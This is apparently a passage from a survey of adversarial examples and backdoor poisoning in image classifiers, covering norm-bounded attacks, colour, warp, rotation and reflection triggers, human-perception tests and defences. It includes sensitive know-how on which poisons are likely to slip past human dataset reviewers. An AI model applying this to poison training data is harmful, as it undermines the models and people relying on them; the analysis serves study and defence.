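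Experiments support this. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L-infinity changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes pictures of digits, house numbers and faces that a generative model made from scratch. Human raters confirmed that the pictures belonged to the intended class, and the pictures got past adversarial training and certified defences. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, large changes to colour and texture also got past image compression and an adversarially trained model.

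None of this makes the original claims false. Carlini and colleagues (2019) argue that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated limit. They add that an attack outside the limit is still worth publishing because it shows that the defence may have limited use in practice.

### Training data are a separate matter

Even a certificate with a very large limit would not protect against poisoning, because it covers only changes to the input of a model whose weights are fixed. A poisoner changes the training data, and so changes the model. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* excludes poisoning and backdoor triggers from its guarantee for a similar reason, and says they need a separate safety analysis.

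Suppose a poisoned classifier labels any picture containing a yellow flower "parrot". A developer could certify its label for a photograph of a dog beside such a flower, and the certificate would correctly guarantee that faint noise cannot change the label from "parrot". A certificate for the same dog without the flower would also be valid, but it would not cover adding the flower, because that change is too large. Both certificates could therefore be correct even though the model is backdoored.

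A norm bound on the poisons limits how different each training image looks from its original, but it doesn't limit what the model learns from them. That depends on what the poisons have in common, how many there are and what labels they carry. A guarantee about training data would need a limit on something else, such as the number of examples an attacker controls.

Rando and colleagues list the poisoning of large language models among the problems where researchers struggle even to say which attacks should count. An attacker can act at several stages of training, and a later stage may overwrite what the model learned in an earlier one. A rigorous experiment also requires training models from scratch with and without the poisons, and one training run can cost millions of dollars.

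Adversarial training can even create poisons by accident. Sharif and colleagues point out that if the limit on pixel change is too loose, some altered images will look like another class to people. A developer who keeps the old labels would then teach the model that an image people read as a 9 is a 7.

### The case for keeping norms

Defenders of norm bounds concede most of these points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that neither L2 nor L-infinity is a perfect model of human perception, but each gives an explicit threat model. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues called the norm-bounded model "highly limited", but defended it because an experiment should be able to prove a security claim wrong. For example, an attack that brings accuracy below 60% would refute the claim that a model gets 60% of pictures right under any L-infinity change of 8/255. Two laboratories can test that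 claim and compare their results, and mathematicians can sometimes prove a version of it. A claim that a model resists plausible changes is closer to what a user wants, but people could argue indefinitely about which changes are plausible.

Rando and colleagues also argue that resistance within the norm bound is necessary, though not sufficient, for resisting realistic attackers. An attacker with no norm bound can still choose to add faint noise, so a model that fails against faint noise almost certainly fails against realistic attackers too. They add that researchers have largely failed to achieve resistance within the bound after a decade of work, and they doubt that a field that cannot solve this well-defined problem will do better with a vague one.

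This is a good argument about finished models, but it doesn't carry over to the review of training images. A reviewer who misses faint noise may still spot a badly pasted flower, and a filter that detects noise may have no way to detect an odd but genuine-looking object. A review's results on norm-bounded poisons, whether good or poor, are therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch visible ones.

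Carlini's 2022 essay reasons that a tight limit makes an attack harder, so an attacker who succeeds within it should also succeed without it. But a defender who stops the restricted attacker still has to deal with the unrestricted one. Carlini regrets that the 2017 paper didn't say that other distances matter, and says the field still hadn't found good ones five years later.

### Larger limits and better distances

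Raising the limit enough to include the changes that matter would also allow changes that erase the image's content. An L-infinity limit of 0.5 would cover the object in the worked example, but it would also let the attacker turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle, since every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. No classifier could be expected to recognise the photograph's original subject from that rectangle. Covering the moved edge requires a limit of 1, which allows every possible picture.

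Another fix is to combine limits, for instance by allowing a small rotation together with a little noise. This covers more changes, and a developer who knows which changes to expect can train for them. However, an attacker who adds objects has a vast number to choose from. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* argues that any single, easily defined type of change is probably not enough, and mentions attacks that are hard to specify mathematically, such as fake eyeglasses and stickers.

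A third proposal replaces the norm with a perceptual distance, a score meant to track how different two pictures look to people. One such score, SSIM, compares the local structure of two pictures and gives 1 if they are identical. Sharif and colleagues found that it can rate similar pictures as different and different pictures as similar. A horse and its slightly rotated copy scored only 0.36, while a portrait and a version with a different actor's face scored 0.95. A newer score, LPIPS, compares how a neural network represents the two pictures. Liu, Zhang and Zhang mention work that uses it in adversarial training to protect against kinds of change the model hasn't seen. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgements in the search for altered pictures.

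Better perceptual scores could help with noise that is small by L-infinity but easy to see in a clear sky. They help much less with visible poisons, because they still measure distance from an original image, and a reviewer who has no original isn't judging that distance. An added flower greatly changes what a person sees, so an accurate perceptual score should be high, and a limit on that score would exclude the flower just as a norm bound does.

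Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on distance. It requires only that the altered picture belong to the set of images that people perceive as clean or would accept as showing the right thing, and it treats the norm bound as a special case. If "people" means the reviewers of a particular dataset, this comes close to the unsuspicious standard. But no formula determines which images belong to that set, so someone has to show the pictures to people and count how many they reject.

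## Changes of colour and style

A reviewer without the original image has little reason to object to a moderate change of colour, even one that alters every pixel, because ordinary photographs of the same scene also vary in colour. A garden photographed at noon and again at sunset gives two very different sets of pixel values. White balance, the camera setting that corrects for the colour of the light, can leave a picture yellowish or bluish. Exposure makes it lighter or darker, and the owner may add a filter before posting it. Many surfaces, such as an umbrella or a painted wall, could also have been a different colour.

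Researchers first used changes of colour and style to fool models that were already trained. Poisons with colour triggers came later. They change images in similar ways but work differently, so success with one kind of attack is weak evidence that the other will succeed.

### Describing a colour in numbers

Image files store amounts of red, green and blue, which makes changes of colour awkward to describe. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) uses hue, saturation and value instead. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, running from red at 0 through yellow, green and blue and back to red at 1. Saturation is colourfulness, with grey at 0. Value is brightness, measured as the largest of the red, green and blue amounts.

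A brown pixel from a dog's coat might have red 180, green 120 and blue 60 on a scale from 0 to 255. Its value is 180/255, or 0.71. Its saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest amounts divided by the largest, (180 − 60)/180, or 0.67. When red is the largest amount, the hue is one sixth of (green − blue)/(largest − smallest), here 1/6 × 60/120, or 0.08. Moving the hue a third of the way round the colour wheel, with saturation and value fixed, gives red 60, green 180 and blue 120, a sea green. Red has changed by 120/255, fifteen times the usual limit of 8/255.

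In a perceptual colour space, equal distances are meant to look like roughly equal differences in colour. The best known is CIELAB, or Lab, in which L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a axis runs from green to red and the b axis from blue to yellow (*Back in Black*, 2021).

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Hue, saturation, value | L, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original brown | 180, 120, 60 | 0.08, 0.67, 0.71 | 56, 18, 42 |
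| After the hue shift | 60, 180, 120 | 0.42, 0.67, 0.71 | 66, −47, 21 |

The value stayed the same but the lightness rose by 10, because green light looks brighter to people than the same amount of red. The pixel moved about 69 units in Lab, whereas brightening the original pixel by 20 levels, as in the earlier worked example, would move it only about 8. These distances don't measure whether the result is plausible, which depends on the object: a sea-green dog is absurd, but an umbrella put through the same shift would look ordinary.

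### Recolouring pictures to fool a finished model

Hosseini and Poovendran shift the hue and saturation of every pixel in a picture by the same amounts but leave value (brightness) unchanged, which preserves outlines and shading. They reason that people recognise objects mainly by shape. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, a standard classifier got 93.6% of ordinary pictures right but only 5.7% of the shifted ones. The 5.7% is a worst-case figure because a program tried up to 1,000 random shifts on each picture until one fooled the classifier, though the first shift was enough for more than 14% of pictures. A model hardened against small pixel changes had an accuracy of 8.4%. Training on colour-shifted pictures raised accuracy to 69.1%.

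Shape explains why people still call a green dog a dog, but it gives no reason to think they would take the picture for a genuine photograph. Hosseini and Poovendran describe their pictures as natural-looking but did not test them on people, and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* calls them unrealistic and easy for people to spot.

*Back in Black* describes ColorFool, a 2020 method that divides a picture into sensitive and non-sensitive regions, keeps the sensitive ones within a natural range of colours, and leaves lightness unchanged everywhere. The sensitive regions are sky, water, plants and people, but not dogs. ColorFool's makers drew up this list themselves, and Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Natural Color Fool* that it rests on intuition, which varies from person to person.

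cAdv, the recolouring method in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, relies on a neural network that has learned to colour black-and-white photographs. It keeps a picture's lightness and has the network repaint the colours, while steering the result towards a wrong answer from the classifier. For each pixel the network also estimates how likely each colour is. Where one colour dominates, as grey does on a road, cAdv supplies samples of the original colour to hold it in place. Where many colours are likely, as on an umbrella, it allows larger changes.

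The experimenters also tried removing these constraints. The colours became unrealistic, but they showed what the classifier responded to. The method tinted a whole picture green, like the grass around most golf carts, to make the classifier label it "golf cart". It coloured the road blue in a picture of a car to get the label "tench", a freshwater fish. Classifiers apparently link some colours with some classes before anyone has poisoned them.

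The companion method, tAdv, changes texture by copying surface patterns from a picture of the attacker's target class. Patterns from a randomly chosen picture left obvious marks. The results looked better when a network represented the source picture and the picture being altered in similar ways.

### The user study of cAdv and tAdv

For each attack, the experimenters showed crowd workers pairs of one altered and one unaltered picture, drawn from 200 altered pictures and their 200 originals. At least ten people judged each pair, and 598 took part in total. A worker guessing at random would pick the altered picture 50% of the time.

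| Change | Largest change to any pixel value | Altered picture chosen as the realistic one |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 0.05 | About 50% |
| Strong noise | 0.35 | 33.2% |
| cAdv, three versions | 0.43 to 0.49 | 43.7% to 47.6% |
| tAdv, four versions | 0.20 to 0.32 | 40.6% to 43.3% |

By this measure, recolouring looked much more realistic than noise that changed the pixels less. This human data supports the objection to pixel limits. However, the 47.6% score is for the most conservative version of cAdv. A fourth version, which had the most freedom to change colours, scored 42.7%. It was also harder to defend against. After image compression, 52% of its pictures still fooled the classifier, compared with 38% for the conservative version.

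The results also depended heavily on the subject. With one version of cAdv, workers chose altered pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 65% of the time and altered pictures of photocopiers only 30% of the time. Faint noise produced a similar gap. The 200 altered pictures made 600 different pairs, so many pairs probably set an altered picture beside an original of a different subject. If so, the scores partly reflect which subjects people find realistic, and a score near 50% is weaker evidence that nobody noticed the colours. Comparing only versions of the same photograph should have cancelled out the effect of the subject. When Fazlija and colleagues had people judge single pictures, cAdv and two other colour attacks all failed.

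### Colours from real scenes

Yuan and colleagues wanted larger changes that would still look natural, so they took their colours from photographs. They built a library from ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled objects, with 20 typical sets of colours for each of 150 kinds of thing. Given a new picture, their program identifies the regions, draws a set of real colours for each, and mixes the sets in proportion to the area that each region covers. It then recolours every pixel x by the same rule:

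x′ = T(x − μ) + μ′

Here μ is the picture's average colour, μ′ is the average of the mixture, and T is a 3-by-3 matrix that makes the spread of colours match as well. The same rule applies to the whole picture, so colours from real trees influence the result but do not guarantee that the tree ends up tree-coloured.

The comparison below comes from the same paper. The experimenters recoloured pictures to fool one model, then tested them on eleven defended models, which misclassified about 16% of the unaltered pictures. "Quality" is the NIMA score, an automatic measure of technical image quality that doesn't require the original picture for comparison. The unaltered pictures scored 5.03.

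| Method | What keeps the colours believable | Misclassified by defended models | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global hue and saturation shift | One shift for the whole picture | 38.1% | 4.92 |
| ColorFool | Natural range for sky, water, plants and people | 34.8% | 4.92 |
| cAdv | A network trained to colour photographs | 27.9% | 4.72 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours from real scenes | 48.1% | 4.94 |

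The quality score is poor evidence of naturalness. The global shift scored level with ColorFool and well above cAdv, although it is the method with the least protection against absurd colours. Such a score may well detect blur or compression damage, but there is no obvious reason for it to fall when a tree is recoloured purple.

One of the defences, turning pictures grey before classifying them, removed much of the effect. The model then misclassified 37.9% of the Natural Color Fool pictures, compared with 26.7% of the unaltered ones. With image compression as the defence, it misclassified 62.6% and 17.4% respectively.

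### Colour as a trigger

All four methods exploit weaknesses that a trained model already has, so the attacker looks for a recolouring that works on each picture. A poisoner instead puts the same change on many training pictures, and training on them creates the weakness.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, used a uniform colour shift as the trigger, adding the same three numbers to every pixel. These were dirty-label poisons. On ImageNet the results were:

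| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.7% |
| 3% | 96.4% | 70.3% |
| 5% | 98.2% | 69.1% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 66.5% |

On three datasets of smaller images, a poisoning rate of 5% gave success rates between 96.3% and 99.7%. Even a randomly chosen colour shift succeeded 87.1% of the time on ImageNet.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes with a little over a thousand training pictures each. If the experimenters used the full training set, a poisoning rate of 3% means more than 30,000 poisons, all labelled as the first class on the list, which in ImageNet is again the tench. A reviewer who opened that class would find it full of dogs, buses and furniture, so the tint would hardly affect whether they became suspicious.

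The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the tint looks natural. Jiang and colleagues limited the colour shift using three automatic scores, including SSIM and LPIPS, that compare each poisoned picture with its original. They argue that a defender who has never seen the original will not notice the shift, yet the scores measure closeness to that original. In a longer journal version, *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, loosening the limit raised the success rate on ImageNet to 99.1% and tightening it lowered the rate to 90.7%. The sample pictures made without any limit look clearly less realistic. Neither version reports a trial with people.

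There is slightly better evidence that photo filters look unsuspicious, because most viewers in the *Hide and Seek* trial did not flag an Instagram filter when they had no original to compare it with. In the *Color Backdoor* experiments, a filter of this kind used as a trigger succeeded 99.1% of the time on CIFAR-10. Compressing the test pictures cut its success rate to 23.2%, while the uniform colour shift's rate fell only from 97.6% to 96.9%.

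A colour trigger can also be real light, such as a tinted lamp, so the photograph contains no edit for a reviewer to find. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) reports a success rate above 98% with a phone's flashlight as the trigger, and in the journal version coloured lenses worked on a real stop sign at least 96% of the time. *Kaleidoscope*, which uses colour filters as triggers, reports a success rate above 84% in the physical world under varying light and camera angles.

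The evidence for changes of style is thinner. It includes the oil-painting trigger in *ProjLens*, which is another dirty-label poison. Other researchers have used a generative network to add a particular kind of weather to pictures, but Jiang and colleagues point out that this attack requires control of the training process, which someone who only contributes pictures doesn't have.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a defence that turns each picture grey and has a network recolour it before passing it to the backdoored model. On the two CIFAR datasets, attack success fell from over 96% to about 7% or less, which is good evidence that the models had learned the colour shift itself. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about four points when the recolouring network was trained on the same poisoned dataset, and by 14 to 16 points when it was trained on a different one. When they instead varied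 the colours during training, the backdoor still worked about 90% of the time.

### Yellow rivers and purple trees

Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, object that recolouring attacks can produce colours that defy common sense, such as a yellow river or a purple tree. A purple oak or a yellow mountain stream would make most reviewers stop, although silt does colour China's Yellow River and jacarandas do flower purple.

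ColorFool's list covers these two cases, water and plants, but not animals or food. cAdv can protect any kind of object, provided that the colours the network is unsure about are also the ones people will accept changes to. Natural Color Fool, which appeared after the objection, starts from colours that real objects have, but mixing them weakens the protection. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving colours alone and blurring the background, as a portrait lens does. They report that this fooled four standard classifiers at high rates.

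A uniform tint is less likely to look suspicious than a recoloured object because it shifts the whole image together, much as a change of light would. Jiang and colleagues chose a uniform shift to keep their images looking natural. However, coloured light scales the amounts of red, green and blue, so black objects stay black, whereas a uniform tint adds a constant amount of colour, which tints black objects too. A careful reviewer might notice bluish shadows, although haze and faded prints can look much the same. Any of these changes can also contradict the text, for instance if a caption mentions a red umbrella that is now green.

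### How networks and people differ

Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, asked 100 people with normal colour vision which of two pairs of coloured squares was more alike. They then checked how often various models' internal representations gave the same answer as the majority, with 50% expected from guessing:

| Model | Agreement with the majority |
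|---|---|
| Vision transformer, trained to classify pictures | 46.5% |
| Convolutional network, trained to classify pictures | 56.5% |
| Convolutional network, trained to transfer artistic styles | 66% |
| Distances in a perceptual colour space | 73% |

Neither classifier did significantly better than guessing. The test was deliberately hard for the convolutional network, because most of the colour pairs were ones where it disagreed with a rival method. On comparisons that included at least one pair where the two methods agreed, the convolutional network matched the majority 71.1% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the vision transformer.

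This gives some reason to distrust LPIPS, and other scores that rely on a network's internal representations, as a guide to how a recoloured picture looks to people. But classifiers do use colour when it helps to predict the label, as the blue road and the colour backdoors show, although Nadler and colleagues suggest that classifiers may drop colour information in favour of texture.

People also notice changes in some colours more than in others. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses human colour vision to justify putting more of a trigger into the blue channel. Blue contributes only about 7% of perceived brightness in the standard formula. This helps most when a change is meant to be invisible, and matters less for a colour cast, which can be obvious and still look ordinary.

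Human vision partly corrects for the colour of the light, which is why a white shirt looks white both at noon and under a yellow lamp. A reviewer who sees a yellowish photograph of a dog will probably attribute the tint to evening light. The training loss doesn't include this correction, so if pictures with one label tend to share a tint, the model can learn to predict the label from the tint.

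## Warps, rotations and reflections

Reviewers often see photographs with bent lines, tilted horizons or reflections in windows. Warps and rotations move a picture's colours around, while a reflection adds light from a second scene. Researchers have used all three as backdoor triggers, often with success rates above 80%. There is much less evidence that people accept the altered images as ordinary photographs.

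### Displacement fields

A displacement field describes a warp. For each pixel of the new picture, it gives the distance and direction to the place in the original where the program reads the colour. For a single row of pixels,

x′(i) = x(i + d(i))

where x is the original row, x′ is the new row and d(i) is the displacement at pixel i. If i + d(i) falls between two pixels, the program mixes their values and gives the nearer one more weight. In this example, a dark area meets a light one between pixels 3 and 4:

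| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Displacement | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Position read | 1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6 |
| New value | 20 | 20 | 100 | 220 | 220 | 220 |

Pixel 3 now takes its value from position 3.4, which gives 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 220 = 100. The edge has moved about 0.4 of a pixel to the left. The other values stayed the same because each was read from an area of even brightness. A small warp therefore does not visibly change a clear sky, where faint noise might show as grain. But pixel 3 has changed by 80 levels, ten times the usual limit of 8.

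In a full picture, every pixel has a horizontal and a vertical displacement, and the program mixes the four nearest pixels. A plain shift uses the same displacement everywhere. In a rotation, the displacement grows with distance from the centre, so a 15° turn moves the middle of each side of a 224-pixel-wide picture by about 29 pixels. In a smooth warp, the displacement varies gradually, like stretching a picture printed on rubber.

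### Moving pixels to fool a finished model

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, searched for a displacement field that would make a trained classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They kept the warp smooth by penalising fields in which neighbouring pixels moved differently. The search needed full access to the model. It succeeded on about 99% of pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. Against models adversarially trained on small pixel changes, it succeeded 30% to 49% of the time, compared with 5% to 23% for two attacks that add noise.

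They also showed 93 people larger photographs, each beside its warped version for two seconds, and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the warps were hard to notice at a glance. But unlike a backdoor trigger, each warp was fitted to one picture and one model.

Much simpler changes also work. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. They tried 775 combinations on each picture and counted the model as correct only if it classified the picture correctly under all of them.

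| Dataset | Correct on ordinary pictures | After one random change | After the worst of 10 random changes | After the worst of all 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Ten guesses did a lot of damage without any knowledge of the model's internals. The pictures may not have looked natural, because the program filled the empty corners with black. Filling the corners with a mirror image instead, or adding a black border around the whole picture, did not remove the model's weakness.

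Tilting or moving a camera can also change the perspective. Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, imitated this with three adjustable points and reported an average success rate of 93.5% in human evaluation on handwritten digits and house numbers. These images contain few of the straight lines and familiar objects that might make a strange perspective obvious in a photograph.

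### WaNet's smooth warp

*WaNet* turned a smooth warp into a backdoor trigger. The attacker generates one random displacement field, smooths it, and applies it to every poisoned picture. These are dirty-label poisons, with all the warped pictures carrying the attacker's target label. The experimenters poisoned 10% of the training data in each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Picture size in pixels | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
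|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 28 × 28 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 32 × 32 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 32 × 32 | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 64 × 64 | 99.3% | 79.0% |

The attacker in this threat model controls the training as well as the data, and hands the finished model to a customer. This attacker has much more power than one who can only contribute pictures to a dataset, and no reviewer checks the training images. Ordinary training on the poisons produced a working backdoor, but the model learned to recognise tiny traces left by the mixing of pixels instead of the warp itself, and an automated defence could detect the backdoor. The experimenters therefore used their control of the training to also teach the model to give correct answers when a picture had a different warp.

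Results are weaker when the attacker controls only the data. Wang and colleagues tried the same kind of warp on an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects, to make the boxes disappear. Poisoning 10% of the data removed 44% of the boxes, and poisoning 20% removed 77%. They also tested the full attack, in which the attacker controls training, on dog photographs 224 pixels wide. It succeeded 99.6% of the time, but the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 66.5%, compared with more than 85% for most other attacks. A customer who tested that model might well reject it. The near-perfect figures on tiny pictures are therefore a poor guide to what a contributor of full-sized photographs could achieve.

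### WaNet's test with people

The human test in *WaNet*, in which 40 briefed people judged 25 traffic signs and their poisoned versions, covered four other attacks as well as the warp. The experimenters collected 2,000 answers per attack:

| Attack | Wrong answers on poisoned pictures | Wrong answers on clean pictures | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
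| Second image blended in | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Faint stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Smooth warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The warp was by far the hardest to spot. In a later trial, Wang and colleagues tested WaNet alongside an object trigger and found an average fooling rate of 35.4%.

In some ways this test was harsher than a real review. Participants were told about the attack beforehand, unlike real reviewers, and they could have compared each warped sign with its original because each set contained both. But the test covered only 25 signs, and it doesn't show how people would judge warped photographs of rooms, streets or pets.

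The 2.3% figure for reflections is the most surprising. People caught nearly all of them, even though the argument for using this trigger is that reflections are natural.

### Rotation as a trigger

A rotation is easier to produce in the real world than a smooth warp, since someone can turn the object. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who can add wrongly labelled pictures to the training data but cannot control training and knows nothing about the model. They avoided the black corners that rotation leaves by cutting each rotated picture out of a larger one.

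In the German traffic sign data, the attacker rotated stop signs and labelled them "speed limit 20". Four pictures turned by 45°, about 0.01% of the training set, made the model misclassify 69% of stop signs turned by the same angle. Poisoning 0.05% of the training set raised this to 90%. When the poisons came from many kinds of sign and the attack had to work on all of them, poisoning 1% gave a success rate of 81%.

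The second dataset had photographs of 100 people's faces. With 1% of the data poisoned, the 45° trigger succeeded more than 98% of the time on both face-recognition models. For object detection, Wu and colleagues pasted tilted bottles into everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the detector labelled 94% to 99% of tilted bottles as people, depending on the angle. In another version, the attacker left the pasted bottles without boxes so that the detector would learn to ignore them. The detector then missed 92% of bottles tilted by 30°, compared with 49% for an unpoisoned detector.

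The backdoor also worked on a real stop sign. The experimenters rotated the sign, photographed it 30 times at each angle, and used the photos to test models trained only on digitally rotated pictures. With 0.05% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 94% at 45° and 52% at 15°.

The smaller angle was generally the weaker trigger. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because clean pictures often tilt slightly, which makes them hard for the model to separate from the poisons. The same problem affected the object detector, which recognised only 69% of upright bottles after training on 15° poisons, down from 86%. *WaNet* had rejected rotations and changes of perspective for a related reason, arguing that ordinary photography produces them and that a poisoned picture could look just like a clean one taken from another viewpoint.

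The more common a change is in ordinary photographs, the less reason a reviewer has to flag it, but the more clean examples there are to teach the model to ignore it. A stop sign rotated 45° works well as a trigger largely because it rarely appears in photographs.

### Reflections as a trigger

A photograph taken through glass combines the scene behind the pane with a reflection of the scene in front of it. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, imitated this in an attack called Refool by adding a second picture to the first:

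x′ = x + r

where x is the original photograph and r is the reflection. They used three kinds of reflection. Some were dim but in focus, others were blurred because the reflected objects were at a different distance, and others were doubled, as happens when both surfaces of a thick pane reflect light. The reflected scenes varied from poison to poison.

The reflection poisons were clean-label, unlike WaNet and the rotated signs. The attacker added reflections to 20% of the pictures in one class, kept their correct labels, and had no control over training.

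| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 3.16% | 91.7% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 2.31% | 85.7% |
| Chinese traffic signs | 0.91% | 91.7% |
| Faces of public figures | 0.57% | 81.3% |
| Twelve ImageNet classes, two models | 3.27% | 82.1% and 75.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three points in every case. The datasets were small, so the lower rates amount to only about 18 Chinese signs and 30 faces.

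These are strong results for poisons with correct labels, but the evidence that the pictures look innocent is weak. Liu and colleagues measured how much the poisoned pictures differed from their originals and found smaller differences than for two rival attacks. A reviewer without the originals cannot make that comparison, and the paper reports no trial with people. The only results from human reviewers here come from the *WaNet* test, which was run by the inventors of a competing attack. It used traffic signs, where reflections are less plausible because most signs are not behind glass. Reflections on a shop window or an aquarium might look much less suspicious, but none of these studies tested that.

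Natural reflections can confuse classifiers. In one example, a model classified a black bear photographed with a reflection as a rocking chair, with 82% confidence. A backdoor could strengthen such a weakness until the model assigns the attacker's label to any picture with a suitable reflection.

### What gives these changes away

People know what many shapes should look like, so they can notice a distortion without seeing the original image. In the *WaNet* test, participants most often caught a sign that should have been round but wasn't quite, and a sign with a slightly curved edge. Real signs can be bent, but bent signs are uncommon in that dataset, so participants were suspicious even though the images looked natural.

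Door frames, shelves and lines of print should be just as revealing. A wide-angle lens bends straight lines symmetrically around the centre of the picture, whereas a random smooth warp can push one part of a door frame left and another right. In text, copies of the same letter should also match, although a crumpled page or a label on a bottle can explain some distortion. People are probably sensitive to misplaced eyes and mouths too, but a reviewer who doesn't know the person may take a mild distortion for an unusual face. A warp is safest in pictures of grass, fur or clouds, where nothing has to be straight. These are reasonable guesses, since none of the human tests of smooth warps reports results by subject.

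Rotating a photograph doesn't bend its lines, but it can make the scene conflict with gravity. A beach snapshot tilted by 15° looks like careless photography, but if only a bottle on a level table is tilted that much, the bottle looks pasted in. Photographs turned by 90° are ordinary in a web collection because phones and websites sometimes get the orientation wrong, while a 45° rotation is harder to explain.

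The pattern is much easier to see when a reviewer looks at many poisoned pictures together. A poisoning rate of 1% on the German signs means nearly 400 rotated pictures, all labelled "speed limit 20". If that class had about 900 clean pictures, the average for a class, roughly three in ten of its pictures would be tilted at the same angle, and most of those would show the wrong sign. Refool's labels are correct, but a reviewer who looked through the target class would find a reflection in one of every five pictures. In a set of face portraits, that many reflections for one person would look odd unless other people's portraits had them too, although a single one would be unremarkable.

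### What ordinary training does to the triggers

Developers often crop, flip or otherwise alter training pictures at random so that the model doesn't depend on details such as an object's position. This is called data augmentation. Wu and colleagues surveyed the training of standard classifiers and detectors and found that none used random rotation.

Rotation during training works well against a rotation trigger if it covers the trigger's angle. The results below are attack success rates on the German signs with 1% of the data poisoned:

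| Random rotation during training | 15° trigger | 30° trigger | 45° trigger | 90° trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Up to 15° either way | 1.1% | 59.5% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Up to 30° either way | 0.7% | 1.0% | 52.1% | 82.3% |
| Up to 45° either way | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 73.6% |

Training with rotations of up to 45° gave only partial protection. It stopped the 30° backdoor from working at 30°, but the model became vulnerable to rotations between 65° and 80°, because the training had also rotated the poisons. On the faces, the same range of rotations cut the 45° trigger's success only from 99.7% to 58.4%. Training with rotations across the full 360° cut success to about zero for every trigger tested, but it can harm accuracy, especially on signs whose meaning depends on direction.

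Rotating the pictures by up to 45° helped little against the tilted bottles. The detector still labelled 94% of bottles tilted by 15° as people, down from 99%, while its recognition of upright bottles fell from 69% to 28%. Rotating the whole picture doesn't change the angle between the bottle and the table, so the model can still use that angle as a trigger.

Cropping doesn't change an object's angle either. Flipping reverses the direction of a tilt, so it might dilute a trigger that leans only one way, but none of these experiments tested flipping separately. Flipping is also unsuitable for signs that distinguish left from right.

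WaNet's warp survived random cropping and rotation on all four datasets, and also flipping on CIFAR-10. Because the attacker ran the training, this shows that the warp can work when training includes those steps, but not that it would survive whatever steps a wary developer chose. The evidence for reflections is more relevant because the attacker supplied only data. Refool succeeded on the sign and face datasets despite random cropping and rotation, which makes sense because neither step stops a reflection from looking like one.

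Liu and colleagues also tried mixup, a training method that blends pairs of pictures and their labels, but it lowered Refool's success only from 91.7% to 87.1%. Running a reflection-removal program on the poisoned pictures before training did little on the German signs, where success fell to 85.0%. It worked better on the ImageNet pictures, where success fell from 82.1% to 36.9% with one model and from 75.2% to 28.1% with the other. The reflection-removal tests favoured the defender, who already knew that the trigger was a reflection.

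## Ordinary objects and edited scenes

A harness on a dog, or a flower beside it, gives a reviewer no obvious reason to suspect a photograph. Attackers can get such an object into training images by selecting photographs that already contain it, placing a real one in front of the camera, or editing it in. Researchers have built working backdoors in all three ways, but nearly always with dirty-label poisons. There is therefore much stronger evidence that these backdoors work than that the poisons would pass review.

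### Photographs that already contain the object

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues taught a model to classify cars with racing stripes as birds. They found 21 such cars among the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, trained on 18 with a little noise added, and kept three for testing. They did the same with 30 green cars and 12 cars in front of a vertically striped wall.

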